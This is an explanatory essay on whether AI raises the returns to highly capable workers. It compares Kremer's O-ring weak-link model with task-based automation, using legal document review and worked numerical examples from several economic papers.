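# Does AI Raise the Returns to Highly Capable Workers? Weak Links and Commoditised Tasks

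## The two effects and the terms needed to compare them

The returns to ability are what a more capable worker gains over a less capable one in output, pay or chances of employment. Artificial intelligence (AI) can change these returns through two simultaneous effects. It can let capable people produce more by taking over tasks that were holding back their work, and it can reduce other people's income by taking over tasks they did for a living. Economists have a model for each effect, and much of their disagreement about AI and skilled work concerns which effect is larger, for whom, and over what period.

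Document review shows both effects at once. In a large lawsuit each side has to hand over its relevant documents, and someone must first read the files to decide which qualify. Law firms used to give this first pass to junior lawyers or to contract attorneys hired by the project. In September 2024 the software company Relativity put on general sale a tool that does the first pass with generative AI. Mike Cichy, who manages litigation support at the law firm Foley & Lardner, described a case in which the tool finished in under a week a review that would have taken more than fifteen people three weeks. Cichy was a satisfied early customer, so his case is probably among the better ones. Joe Patrice, who covered the launch in Above the Law's *RIP To Human First Pass Document Review* (2024), thought it good news for attorneys who wanted higher-level work and bad news for contract attorneys.

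The partner who leads the lawsuit gets the documents two weeks sooner and can spend more time on strategy. The contract attorney was paid for hours of reading, which software now does for much less. According to ComplexDiscovery's trade-press article *We Wanted Smarter Legal Tech, but Instead Got an Expensive Dependency*, AI review costs $0.11 to $0.50 per document, while human reviewers charged $1.50 to $3.00 two years earlier. For a case with 100,000 documents, the bill falls from $150,000–$300,000 to $11,000–$50,000.

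The replacement has been gradual and is still partial. Courts have accepted older kinds of machine-assisted review since 2012, and those tools could already cut the number of documents needing human review by 80 to 90 per cent. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) expressed doubt that language models would largely replace traditional review that year. But the direction of change for the partner and the contract attorney has been the same for more than a decade.

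### The claim and how firmly its proponents hold it

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin suggested in a 2026 episode of their podcast, *Justified Posteriors*, that AI may increase what very able people gain from their ability by removing the weak links that hold them back, while also taking over tasks that have become commoditised. In the episode, "The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages", they reread Michael Kremer's 1993 paper on "O-ring" production, in which every task has to go well for the product to be worth much. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. They compared it with the task-based model of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do.

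Their main example is a successful podcaster who no longer has to edit his own recordings. He can prepare better and attract better guests, and because his audience is attached to him, nobody else can easily take his place. Benzell added that the podcaster can gain without working harder, because if editing was his weak point, fixing it raises the value of everything else he does. Fradkin applied the same reasoning to programmers. He thinks pessimists underestimate the share who will earn more, but he regards those who do outsourced, commoditised programming as highly at risk.

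Both hosts think that O-ring logic fits best at the smallest scale. They gave it a weight of about 80 per cent for the individual worker and 20 to 30 per cent for the economy as a whole. For firms, they answered a related question, whether close dependence between workers is the main reason well-paid people cluster in the same firms. Benzell put the probability at 70 per cent, and Fradkin moved from 60 to 65 per cent during the episode. They put the probability that such dependence is the main reason for income gaps between countries at 25 and 30 per cent.

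These numbers are stated beliefs, not measurements. Benzell called the question vague, and the hosts never settled whether "80 per cent" is the probability that the O-ring model is better or the share of work that it describes. The only evidence they examined before revising their views was Kremer's theoretical paper. In the next episode, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*, they asked Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, how strongly the tasks within a job depend on one another. He suspected that the answer varies a great deal between jobs and said that economists do not yet have good data on it.

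Their reasons are more useful than the figures. A person's abilities come as a package. Someone who is smart and strong but lazy is a bad worker, and no employer can hire the strength without the laziness. A firm has more flexibility. A chipmaker cannot avoid the thousand steps that all have to go right in its factory, but it can contract out its cleaning. Across an economy, buyers can also switch to a different product. Benzell gave the example of space travel, where the shuttle was once the only way up, so its weak link could stop everything. Customers can now choose among several launch systems, each with its own weak link. For the same reason, he expects any particular weak link to matter less over time.

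The market for legal work already offers some of this choice. Nick West, a partner at the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI is forcing big law to rethink business as usual* (2026) that some clients are content with 90 per cent quality. A client who will accept that quality at a lower price is not buying an O-ring product and will pay little extra for excellence in the last tenth.

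Benzell also made a forecast that goes beyond the original claim. He expects AI to make new and more complicated kinds of production possible faster than it removes uncertain steps from the old ones. If so, more steps would have to go right, and the gaps between strong and weak workers and firms would widen. He said he could see both changes happening and offered the forecast as a guess about which would be faster.

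### Tasks, weak links and marginal product

A *task* is one activity within production, such as chopping vegetables, seasoning or washing plates in a restaurant. A *job* is the bundle of tasks that one person does, so a cook's job may include chopping and seasoning but not washing plates. A task is different from a skill. Goldfarb insisted on this when Benzell asked what would happen if a machine automated a basketball player's height: a machine can take over something a player does, but it is unclear what taking over height would mean.

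A *weak link* is a necessary task whose poor performance limits the value of all the other tasks. Diners will not return to a restaurant that serves excellent food on dirty plates. A *commoditised task* is one that many suppliers do equally well, so buyers choose on price. Washing plates is also a commoditised task, since many people and several makes of machine can do it to the same standard.

One task can therefore be both a weak link and commoditised. The first depends on how the task fits into the rest of production, and the second on how many others can supply it. Document review was a potential weak link for the partner, because a slow or careless review could damage the whole case, and a commoditised task for the contract attorney, because many other people could do the reading. The Benzell and Fradkin claim therefore does not require AI to automate two different sorts of task, since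 automating one task can raise the returns of someone who relied on it and lower the returns of someone who sold it.

Two inputs are *complements* if more of one raises the value of the other, and *substitutes* if more of one lowers it. A second oven makes an extra cook more useful, while a dishwashing machine makes an extra worker at the sink less useful. Economists measure this value by *marginal product*, the extra output from one more unit of an input when everything else stays the same. If a kitchen serves 80 meals an evening with two cooks and 100 with three, the marginal product of the third cook is 20 meals.

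Now suppose the owner buys a machine that prepares most of the ingredients, and the kitchen can serve 130 meals with two cooks and 135 with three. With three cooks, output per cook has risen from about 33 meals to 45, but the marginal product of the third cook has fallen from 20 meals to 5. The machine is a substitute for the third cook even though it raises output per cook. This matters for pay because, in a competitive market, an employer will pay a worker at most the value of what that worker adds.

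### What "returns" can mean

People who disagree about whether AI raises the returns to ability are often measuring different things. Some measure how much more, or how much better, capable workers produce than less capable ones. Others measure the gap in pay between them, or how many people of a given ability employers want.

A worker's output can rise without a matching rise in pay, because someone else may keep the gain. Axiom, which supplies lawyers to corporate legal departments and so competes with law firms, found that only 6 per cent of firms passed their efficiency gains on through lower fees, while 34 per cent charged more for work done with AI, as ComplexDiscovery reported. In a separate survey of 657 in-house legal staff, nearly 60 per cent had noticed no savings from their outside lawyers' use of AI. The gains a law firm keeps become profit for the partners who own it. A partner's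 higher output may therefore raise their income almost automatically, whereas a salaried associate who reviews contracts twice as fast has to bargain for a share.

Pay and jobs can move in opposite directions. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans gives the example of an accounting clerk whose software takes over routine bookkeeping. The remaining work is handling exceptions, solving problems and talking to clients, which fewer people can do. The clerks who stay may earn more, but there may be fewer of them. In that case, a study would need to measure both wages and employment to find the rising returns and the shrinking occupation.

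Law may show a similar split between grades of staff. The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reports that vacancies for paralegals, who support lawyers without being qualified themselves, have fallen by more than 60 per cent since 2023, while the number of qualified solicitors has continued to grow. Vacancies count new openings, not people in work, and although the fall coincides with the spread of AI, it could also have other causes. Still, the figures are consistent with a change in the number of jobs, which a comparison of salaries would miss.

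Any gap, in output or in pay, can also be stated in two ways. The *absolute* return to ability is the difference between what the more able and the less able worker produce or earn. The *proportional* return is the ratio. Imagine two analysts who write reports, first without AI and then with it:

- Without AI: 10 reports a week against 5, a difference of 5 and a ratio of 2.
- With AI: 16 reports a week against 10, a difference of 6 and a ratio of 1.6.

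The weaker analyst has improved by 100 per cent and the stronger by 60 per cent, so a study that measures percentage gains would find that AI narrows the gap. But the stronger analyst's lead in reports per week has grown. Both descriptions are correct. An employer filling one position cares about the absolute difference, because it is the extra output the better candidate would bring. Measures of inequality usually use ratios.

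The choice between the difference and the ratio matters more once prices are included. If each report used to sell for $100, the stronger analyst's 5 extra reports brought in $500 more a week. If AI makes reports so easy to produce that the price drops to $50, 6 extra reports bring in only $300 more. The ratio stays at 1.6 whatever the price. So commoditisation can reduce the money value of being better at a task even as the better worker's lead in output grows.

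### The levels at which the effects appear

The balance between the two effects can differ across five levels: the person, the job, the team or firm, the occupation and the economy. For a person, it depends on which of their own tasks limits the rest and what happens when AI takes that task over. For a job, it depends on which tasks remain and whether the worker does them better with the time saved. In the lawsuit, the partner gains at both levels.

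At the level of the *team or firm*, the partner's position is less favourable. Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins, in the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *From up or out to up and out*, describe the traditional firm as a pyramid in which revenue from the high-volume work of many juniors supports a smaller number of partners. When AI automates the juniors' work, the partners' judgement becomes the constraint on what the firm can do, as Canadian Lawyer's *AI is making the partner the new bottleneck in law firms* (2026) also argues. That scarcity should make their judgement more valuable, but the partners also lose the income from the juniors' hours, so even the most capable people in the firm feel both effects.

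An *occupation* is everyone who does the same kind of job, across all firms. This level includes the contract attorneys and paralegals, along with any new work that appears. Alexander Behrens, a partner at the law firm Allen & Overy Shearman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that clients now hire law firms just to check what AI has produced. The *economy* also includes the clients who pay less, the reviewers who find other work or fail to, and people who could not previously afford a lawyer. David Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios (*AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline*, 2026) that firms may be preparing for a world that needs fewer human lawyers, but that AI may also open up legal business in needs that nobody serves today.

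## Why weak-link production rewards ability, and whose weak link matters

Economists have often assumed that a worker who is twice as good as average is equivalent to two average workers. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, argued that this is wrong for many products. Two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one, and a company with an excellent product can still fail because of bad marketing.

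In Kremer's model a firm's product takes n tasks, with one worker on each. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after the worker has done the task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the job perfectly 95 times in 100 and ruins the product the other five times. It could also describe someone who always leaves a flaw that takes 5 per cent off the price. Leaving out capital and a constant for the firm's general productivity, output is all the qualities multiplied together:

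output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Small differences in skill compound over many tasks. Ten workers with skill 0.99 produce 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90 of full value, while ten with skill 0.95 produce only 0.60. Each worker in the better firm is about 4 per cent more skilled, yet the firm's output is 51 per cent higher.

Because the qualities multiply, the value of one person's skill depends on everyone else's. In the firm with ten workers at 0.99, raising one worker's q by 0.01 adds 0.0091 to output. If one of that worker's colleagues drops to 0.50, the same improvement adds only 0.0046. In Kremer's example of a whole economy, if quality halves in two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, output and the return to skill in every other task both fall by 75 per cent. People in the other tasks then have less reason to train.

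Improving a weak task has the reverse effect, as it did for the podcaster who no longer had to edit. If AI raises the weak colleague's task from 0.50 back to 0.99, the skill of the other nine workers becomes worth about twice as much, although none of them has improved.

### Why able workers end up together, and why their pay is skewed

*Sorting* is the tendency of able workers to work in the same firms as other able workers. Suppose there are two workers with a q of 0.9, two with a q of 0.5, and two firms that each need two tasks done.

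- Sorted pairs produce 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 1.06 in total.
- Mixed pairs produce 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 each, or 0.90 in total.

The difference of 0.16 is the square of the skill gap, (0.9 − 0.5)², so it is positive whenever the workers differ. Competition between employers produces the sorted outcome. A firm that already has a 0.9 worker gains 0.36 by hiring a second one instead of a 0.5 worker. A firm that has a 0.5 worker gains only 0.20 by hiring a 0.9 worker instead of another 0.5 worker, so it is outbid.

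If each pair shares what it produces, the strong workers get 0.405 each and the weak ones 0.125, so the strong workers earn 3.2 times as much with 1.8 times the skill. With n tasks, pay rises with the nth power of skill. For ten tasks, workers at 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 earn in the proportions 0.39, 0.60 and 0.90, so equal steps in skill bring increasingly large steps in pay. If skills are spread evenly around the average, pay will therefore have a long upper tail. Capital lengthens the tail, because firms give better equipment to people who are less likely to waste it. If capital takes a third of income, pay for ten tasks rises with the fifteenth power of skill rather than the tenth. The 0.99 worker then earns 86 per cent more than the 0.95 worker, instead of 51 per cent more.

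Sorting and skewed pay depend on different assumptions. Workers sort as long as a better colleague makes one's own skill more valuable. Pay becomes skewed only if there are also increasing returns, so that a 1 per cent rise in everyone's skill raises output by more than 1 per cent. If we take the square root of output in the four-worker example, sorted pairs still produce more than mixed pairs (1.40 against 1.34), but the strong pair produces only 1.8 times as much as the weak pair, the same as the ratio of their skills. Kremer concentrated on increasing returns but treated their presence as an empirical question whose answer probably differs between industries. Evidence that able people cluster in the same firms therefore does not show that pay rises steeply with ability.

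The order of the tasks matters too. One of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas, another would paint most of the figure, and Rembrandt would then paint the face and hands. A mistake at the end destroys everything done before it, so when tasks are done in sequence, the best workers do the last ones, and pay rises most steeply with skill in those tasks.

### More tasks or fewer

Firms in the model choose how many tasks their product involves. Adding a task reduces output by about 1 per cent if workers' skill level is 0.99, and by 5 per cent if it is 0.95. Firms with better workers therefore make more complicated products, such as aircraft rather than textiles.

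AI could raise or lower this number. Suppose AI takes over five of the ten tasks and does them perfectly in every firm. Output rises to 0.95 in the strong firm and 0.77 in the weak one, and the strong firm's lead falls from 51 per cent to 23 per cent because its workers' advantage at those five tasks is now worth nothing. If AI instead enables a new product that requires twenty human tasks, the lead grows to 128 per cent. Benzell's forecast that gaps will widen assumes that the second change will outpace the first.

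### Objections to the model

Kremer and Maskin (1996), in *Wage Inequality and Segregation by Skill*, showed that sorting need not follow if some tasks are more sensitive to skill than others. They considered a firm with a manager and an assistant in which the manager's skill counts twice:

output = assistant's q × (manager's q)²

With workers at skill levels of 0.9 and 0.7, pairs of equally skilled workers produce 0.729 + 0.343 = 1.07, while mixed pairs with the better worker as manager produce 1.13. Mixed pairs do better here because putting a very able person in the assistant's job wastes some of that person's ability. But if the weaker workers are at 0.5, equally skilled pairs produce more, 0.85 against 0.81. Mixed pairs produce more only when the better worker is less than about 1.62 times as skilled as the other.

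Backup reverses the result. If two pilots can each fly the plane alone, the flight fails only if both fail. Suppose two pilots each succeed with probability 0.9 and two others with probability 0.5. Crews of equal ability succeed with probabilities 0.99 and 0.75, an average of 1.74 successful flights out of two. Mixed crews succeed with probability 0.95 each, an average of 1.90. Kremer used aircraft as the example of a critical task where it is best to match the strongest workers with the weakest.

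Another problem is that a firm can contain several production functions. On Justified Posteriors, Benzell gave the example of a conglomerate that lends money and builds jet engines, where a loan officer's mistakes do not spoil the engines. The hosts thought of Walmart as two production functions, one for managers who depend closely on one another and one for store workers whose labour is largely commoditised. Walmart is one of the largest employers, but it did not grow by hiring only the strongest workers.

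People with similar pay could also end up in the same firms for reasons unrelated to weak links. Fradkin suggested that wealthy partners may feel bad about paying their secretaries little, so they pay more and attract the best secretaries. Firms may share profits by custom. A glamorous employer attracts talented applicants for every kind of job, and a firm that contracts out its cleaning removes its lowest-paid workers from the payroll.

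Wage records support several of these explanations at once:

- Hong (2025) estimated that when the average quality of a worker's colleagues rises by one standard deviation, the worker's own wage rises by 8 per cent. Better colleagues in a previous job raised the current wage by 2 per cent. Those former colleagues no longer contribute to the work, so the effect probably comes from what the worker learned from them.
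- In US data, Herkenhoff, Lise and colleagues (2019), in *Production and learning in teams*, also found that good colleagues make each other more productive. Workers caught up with more knowledgeable colleagues, who were not dragged down in return. The market sorted people more than was efficient, because less knowledgeable workers had too few chances to learn.
- Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025), in *Labor Market Matching, Wages, and Amenities*, allowed for workers' preferences between employers. In Swedish data they found that things other than money explained much of the spread in wages, and that sorting was meaningful but imperfect.

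Freund (2024), in *Superstar Teams*, gives a different reason why colleagues depend on one another. When a colleague is weak, an able worker has to cover more tasks, including some they are slow at. The resulting loss of output is larger when people are more specialised, and largest for the most able workers. The best team has members of similar overall talent who are good at different things. Sorting stays imperfect because firms meet applicants by chance and waiting for a better one is expensive.

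German wage records fit this account. Sorting was stronger in industries with complex work, such as architecture and chemicals, than in accommodation services or furniture making. The share of wage differences that lies between workplaces rose by 24 percentage points between 1985–1992 and 2010–2017. Freund's model produces a rise of 21 points, and growing specialisation accounts for about 65 per cent of it. The model has no increasing returns, so able workers can work together without pay rising as steeply with ability as it does in Kremer's version.

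### How tightly a weak link binds

O-ring production is close to one case of a more general formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For two tasks of equal importance it is:

output = (½q₁^ρ + ½q₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The *elasticity of substitution*, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one task can replace another. Jones (2010) points out in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* that the CES function is a kind of average, and that lowering the elasticity gives more weight to the worst input. The table shows this effect for one task at 0.9 and another at 0.5.

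| Elasticity of substitution | Output is the | Output at 0.9 and 0.5 | After raising the weak task to 0.8 | After raising the strong task to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | ordinary average | 0.70 | 0.85 (+21%) | 0.75 (+7%) |
| 1 | geometric mean | 0.67 | 0.85 (+26%) | 0.71 (+5%) |
| 0.5 | harmonic mean | 0.64 | 0.85 (+32%) | 0.67 (+4%) |
| 0 | lower of the two | 0.50 | 0.80 (+60%) | 0.50 (0%) |

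When the elasticity is zero, output depends only on the weak link, so effort spent on the strong task is wasted. When it is infinite, the strong task can make up for the weak one, and the weak task offers the larger gain here only because it has more room to improve. The formula also allows the opposite extreme, where output equals the better of the two tasks, as in markets where only the best performance sells.

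When the elasticity is below one, the weak task also limits total output. With an elasticity of 0.5, someone whose weak task stays at 0.5 can never produce more than 1.0, however good they become at the other task. Jones has since worked with Christopher Tonetti on what such limits mean for economy-wide growth. In the 2010 paper, on gaps between rich and poor countries, Jones found that complementarity often had smaller effects than one might expect, because there were usually ways to substitute around the weak input.

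Kremer's production function has an elasticity of substitution of one between the qualities of different tasks, so higher quality in one task can partly make up for lower quality in another. For example, two tasks done at qualities of 0.9 and 0.5 produce the same output as two tasks both done at about 0.67. With two tasks, output is the square of the geometric mean of their qualities, and the squaring creates the increasing returns. Jones describes the same model as having zero elasticity between quantities, because extra workers on one task cannot replace a missing worker on another.

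### Weak links within one person

The same arithmetic applies when one person does every task, which is where Benzell and Fradkin thought O-ring logic fits best. For example, two consultants might each analyse data and then write a report, with output equal to the quality of the analysis times the quality of the writing. An AI system can write at a quality of 0.8.

In case one, consultant A analyses at 0.9 and writes at 0.5, while consultant B does both at 0.6. Without AI, they produce 0.45 and 0.36. When AI does the writing, they produce 0.72 and 0.48. The gap between them grows from 0.09 to 0.24, and the ratio from 1.25 to 1.5. Writing was holding A back, and B gained less from the same help because B's analysis is weaker.

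In case two, A does both tasks at 0.9, while B analyses at 0.9 and writes at 0.5. Without AI, A produces 0.81 and B produces 0.45. A writes better than the AI, so A keeps writing and stays at 0.81. B hands the writing to the AI and rises to 0.72. The gap shrinks from 0.36 to 0.09, and the ratio from 1.8 to 1.125.

AI therefore favours able people with uneven skills over those who are good at everything, provided it takes over a task they do badly. If the AI in case one analysed data at 0.95 and left the writing to people, A would produce 0.475 and B 0.57. B would be ahead because A's best skill would have lost its value. These examples leave out the focus effect, which is the gain in quality when a worker freed from some tasks spends the time on the rest.

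Uneven ability is common even among people at the top of their field. The best salespeople, for example, are usually not the best sales managers, according to the newsletter One Useful Thing. A doctor has to diagnose, treat, advise, fill in expense reports and oversee staff, and is unlikely to be equally good at all of these. Large organisations have traditionally covered such weak spots by giving the work to someone else.

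### How the gap changes as AI improves

In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers (2025) formalise this reasoning in a model of experiments that give some workers an AI tool and compare their output with that of others. A job consists of two equally important tasks, combined through a CES function. There are two kinds of worker, and one produces more than the other before the AI is introduced. Each worker delegates exactly the tasks that the AI does better than they do. The workers, the tasks and the time spent on each task are fixed, and inequality is the difference in output between the two workers.

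Their main result is that the gap often changes direction as the AI gets better. The pattern depends on whether skills are positively correlated across workers, so that whoever is better at one task is also better at the other. Suppose A does both tasks at 0.9, and B does them at 0.6 and 0.5. As AI improves at the second task, their outputs change as follows:

- With no AI, A produces 0.81 and B 0.30, a gap of 0.51.
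- With AI at 0.7, only B uses it. B rises to 0.42, and the gap falls to 0.39.
- With AI at 0.9, it matches A. B reaches 0.54, and the gap is 0.27.
- With AI at 1.0, both use it. They produce 0.90 and 0.60, and the gap is back up to 0.30.

Once the AI is better than both workers, each further improvement multiplies what they do on the first task, where A is stronger. The absolute gap between them then stops shrinking and starts to grow, and it keeps growing because quality has no upper limit in Benzell and Myers's version. The ratio between them does not rise again. In the example it falls from 2.7 to 1.5 and stays there.

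If skills are negatively correlated, each worker is better at one of the tasks. Automating the more productive worker's weak task widens the gap between them from the start, as in case one. Automating the less productive worker's weak task narrows the gap until that worker catches up, then widens it as that worker moves ahead. An experiment that measured only the size of the gap before and after could find no change even though the two workers had swapped places.

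AI narrows the gap between workers faster when it improves at both tasks together than when it improves much faster at one. Workers become fully equal only if AI surpasses everyone at every task, and Benzell and Myers stress that real jobs include tasks AI cannot do, at which people will still differ.

Which of these patterns applies depends on how skills are correlated across workers. Earlier studies found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.7 between cognitive and social skills, and about −0.4 to −0.6 between social and manual skills. Benzell and Myers also looked at the admission-test scores of 1,618 American workers and found a correlation of 0.61 between mathematics and verbal ability. It was close to 0.8 in some fields, such as professional services and food preparation, and between 0.3 and 0.5 in others, such as law and the information sector. They found no field with a negative correlation.

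This could explain why most early experiments with generative AI found that weaker workers gained more. The experiments tested AI on cognitive tasks, where people who are good at one task tend to be good at others, at a time when the AI was better than the weakest workers but not the strongest. The model implies that the absolute gap between stronger and weaker workers should be growing again for any task at which AI has since overtaken the best workers.

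If firms match workers perfectly on total output, as in Kremer's model, everyone in a firm is equally productive overall, so anyone better than a colleague at one task must be worse at another. In their O-ring version, Benzell and Myers prove that skills are then negatively correlated inside every firm, even if they are positively correlated in the population. An experiment within one selective firm could therefore find that AI widens gaps, even if an experiment with the same tool on the general public finds that it narrows them. Real sorting is imperfect, so the effect is weaker in practice, and it would disappear with random hiring.

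The model's least realistic assumption is probably that people know when the AI is better than they are. Some experiments have found that workers did worse with AI than without it. If knowing when to rely on AI is a skill, it acts as another task in the job, and an otherwise able person may be weak at it.

### Judgement as the remaining task

In all of these examples, the person who gains most is the one who is best at whatever AI leaves to people. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), what AI leaves to people is judgement. The paper separates judgement from *implementation skill*, the ability to carry out a piece of work, and divides judgement into two kinds. *Opportunity judgement* is the ability to notice that something could be started or improved, and *payoff judgement* is the ability to know which action to take in a given situation.

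A designer uses opportunity judgement repeatedly, finding and making one improvement to a product after another until no further idea comes. If the chance of seeing another improvement is γ each time, the average number of improvements is γ/(1 − γ). That is 4 for a designer with a γ of 0.8 and 9 for one with a γ of 0.9. Suppose design software raises the net value of each improvement from $100 to $150. The value of the weaker designer's work rises from $400 to $600 and the stronger designer's from $900 to $1,350, so the gap grows from $500 to $750, while the ratio stays at 2.25. The software makes noticing improvements more valuable, even though it doesn't identify which ones are worth making.

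Payoff judgement matters when AI makes predictions, such as a medical diagnosis, because an accurate diagnosis helps only if the doctor knows what to do about it. Suppose the right treatment is worth 100 and the wrong one is worth −50. If AI raises the accuracy of diagnosis from 0.7 to 0.9, the average value of treating a patient goes from 55 to 85. A doctor who can identify a treatment nine times in ten gains 27 of those 30 points per patient, and one who can do so three times in ten gains 9. But people put in less effort when a tool helps them, and if they cut back so much that the work succeeds less often, the tool and payoff judgement stop being complements.

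Implementation skill, by contrast, loses value. Less skilled workers need more effort to reach a given result, so the tool saves them more. In the version of the model with explicit formulas, a worker with half the implementation skill gets twice the benefit from the tool on each improvement.

Agrawal and colleagues combine these forces and find that pay inequality can follow a U shape, first falling as the tool replaces implementation skill and then rising as it amplifies differences in opportunity judgement. Inequality falls at first only if workers differ enough in implementation skill compared with opportunity judgement. If they differ only in judgement, it rises from the start. The formulas also give a U shape when everyone has the same judgement, but this seems to be an artefact, because the less skilled worker overtakes the more skilled one only at a point where the formula requires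 negative effort. A safer conclusion is that skill at a task stops mattering once the tool does all of it, leaving differences in judgement.

The U shape resembles the pattern that Benzell and Myers found, but the two models treat skills differently. Agrawal and colleagues assume that implementation skill and judgement are independent, whereas in Benzell and Myers's model the correlation between skills determines the outcome. If good judges also tend to be good at implementation, they lose part of their lead during the early fall in inequality, but if they tend to be poor at it, AI removes their weak link and they pull ahead sooner.

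There is little evidence that measures implementation and judgement separately. Agrawal and colleagues cite an experiment at a university debating competition in which AI made weaker debaters' arguments clearer and helped stronger debaters with credibility, rhetoric and refutation. They interpret clarity as implementation and the rest as judgement, but the experiment was not designed to separate the two.

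They also compare a person using a tool with a system that works alone. The system's judgement has to be fixed in advance, so it misses some opportunities that a person would notice, and these losses build up. If the person has a γ of 0.9 and the system detects only nine-tenths as many opportunities, its γ is 0.81. The average number of improvements then falls by more than half, from 9 to about 4.3, because the work stops at the first failure to identify what to do next.

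From this they conclude that better tools could make full automation less attractive, since each improvement raises the value of the person's more flexible judgement. But in this comparison they improve only the person's tool and leave the autonomous system unchanged. If AI developers raise the system's γ from 0.81 to 0.9, it makes as many improvements as the person does, and the person no longer has an advantage in noticing opportunities.

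## What happens inside a job when some of its tasks are automated

A worker who hands a task to AI can spend the saved time on other tasks, which the earlier example of the two consultants ignored. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) include this effect in their model in *O-Ring Automation*. They apply Kremer's multiplication of qualities to the tasks within one person's job and let the worker divide a fixed amount of time among them. Gans gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and can prepare better for a difficult negotiation.

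### The focus effect and the break-even machine

A job has n tasks and the worker has h hours. When the worker does a task by hand, its quality is a times the hours spent on it, where a is the worker's skill and is the same for every task. Output is the n qualities multiplied together. It is highest when the worker splits the time equally, which gives each task h/n hours:

output before = (ah/n)ⁿ

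The firm can rent a machine for any task. The machine works at a fixed quality θ (theta), costs r per task and takes none of the worker's time. If machines do k of the tasks, the worker divides the same h hours among the n − k that remain:

output after = θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The higher quality of the remaining tasks is the focus effect. Setting the two outputs equal gives the machine quality at which the firm produces exactly as much as before:

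break-even θ = (ah/n) × ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

Here ah/n is the quality the worker used to reach, and the term that multiplies it is always below one. Output can therefore rise even if the machine is worse at the task than the worker was. If a machine takes one task out of ten, each of the other nine gets 11 per cent more time, and nine improvements of 11 per cent multiply output by 2.6. Output then rises overall as long as the machine's quality is above about 39 per cent of the worker's old quality.

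| Tasks done by machines, out of 10 | Time on each remaining task | Output if machines match the worker's old quality (before = 1) | Break-even quality, as a share of the worker's old quality | Break-even if quality rises with the square root of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 2.6 | 39% | 62% |
| 5 | 2 times | 32 | 50% | 71% |
| 6 | 2.5 times | 39 | 54% | 74% |
| 9 | 10 times | 10 | 77% | 88% |
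| 10 | none left | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The break-even quality rises with the number of machines because more of the product depends on them and fewer tasks benefit from the worker's attention. Once machines do all ten tasks, the worker has no remaining tasks to focus on, so the machines have to be as good as the worker was.

The gains in the third column are too large to take literally. They come from assuming that quality grows in proportion to time without limit, but a lawyer who spends twice as long on each part of a case does not produce something 32 times as valuable. In the last column, quality rises only with the square root of time, so four times the hours bring twice the quality. The focus effect remains, but the machines have to be considerably better. The focus effect is zero in a task where extra time adds nothing to quality.

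### What partial automation does to the returns to ability

The formulas also imply something about able workers, though what follows is a deduction from the model and not evidence about real jobs. Output varies with aⁿ before automation and with aⁿ⁻ᵏ afterwards, so each task that a machine takes over is one fewer in which skill compounds. Suppose an ordinary worker has a quality of 1 in each of ten tasks, the machines also have a quality of 1, and another worker is 20 per cent abler:

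- With no machines, the abler worker produces 6.2 against 1, a difference of 5.2 and a ratio of 6.2.
- With machines doing five tasks, the abler worker produces 79.6 against 32, a difference of 47.6 and a ratio of 2.5.
- With machines doing nine tasks, the abler worker produces 12 against 10, a difference of 2 and a ratio of 1.2.

The ratio between the two workers' output falls with every task that is automated, whatever the machine's quality. The absolute gap grows until machines do half the job and then shrinks. Better machines can keep it large, because their quality multiplies both workers' output. With nine tasks automated, the gap would still be wider than at the start if the machines were at least 11 per cent better than the ordinary worker was before automation.

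More able workers also have reason to hand over fewer tasks while machine quality is low, because the quality at which handing over a task breaks even rises in proportion to the worker's own skill. If the machines are free and have a quality of 0.55, the ordinary worker does best by handing over three tasks and the more able worker by handing over two.

The falling ratio depends on the assumption that an abler person is better at every task by the same margin. If the abler worker is instead 20 per cent better only at the five tasks that stay with people, they produce 2.5 times as much as the ordinary worker both before and after automation, while the absolute gap grows from 1.5 to 47.6. If that worker is also 20 per cent worse at the tasks the machines take, they start 18 per cent behind the ordinary worker and end up producing 2.5 times as much. A worker who was better only at the automated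 tasks loses the whole advantage.

How much of their lead the best people in a job keep therefore depends on how much of it comes from the tasks people still do. A law partner's reputation probably never rested on reading documents quickly, so the partner should keep most of their proportional lead when software does the reading. In jobs made up of cognitive tasks, the best people probably lose part of their lead, because people who are strong in one of the cognitive skills that Benzell and Myers measured tend to be strong in the others.

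### Why firms automate several tasks at once

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating one task changes what the firm gains from automating the next. Firms may therefore automate several tasks at once, and adoption can jump even when the machines improve smoothly.

For example, suppose that the quality of a task rises with the square root of the time the worker spends on it, that a ten-task job produces $100 a day without machines, and that machines match the worker's old quality and rent for $90 a day per task. One machine raises output to $161, which leaves $71 after rent, less than the original $100. Two machines leave $64, three leave $78, four leave $103, five leave $116 and six leave $85. A firm that tried only one machine would conclude that automation is unprofitable, although five would have raised its income by 16 per cent. If the machines were 1 per cent worse, no number of them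 would be profitable, so a 1 per cent improvement takes the firm from using none to using five.

*Workflows and Automation* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which doing a task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a related group then adds little, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the work machines cannot do. Automating the rest adds more.

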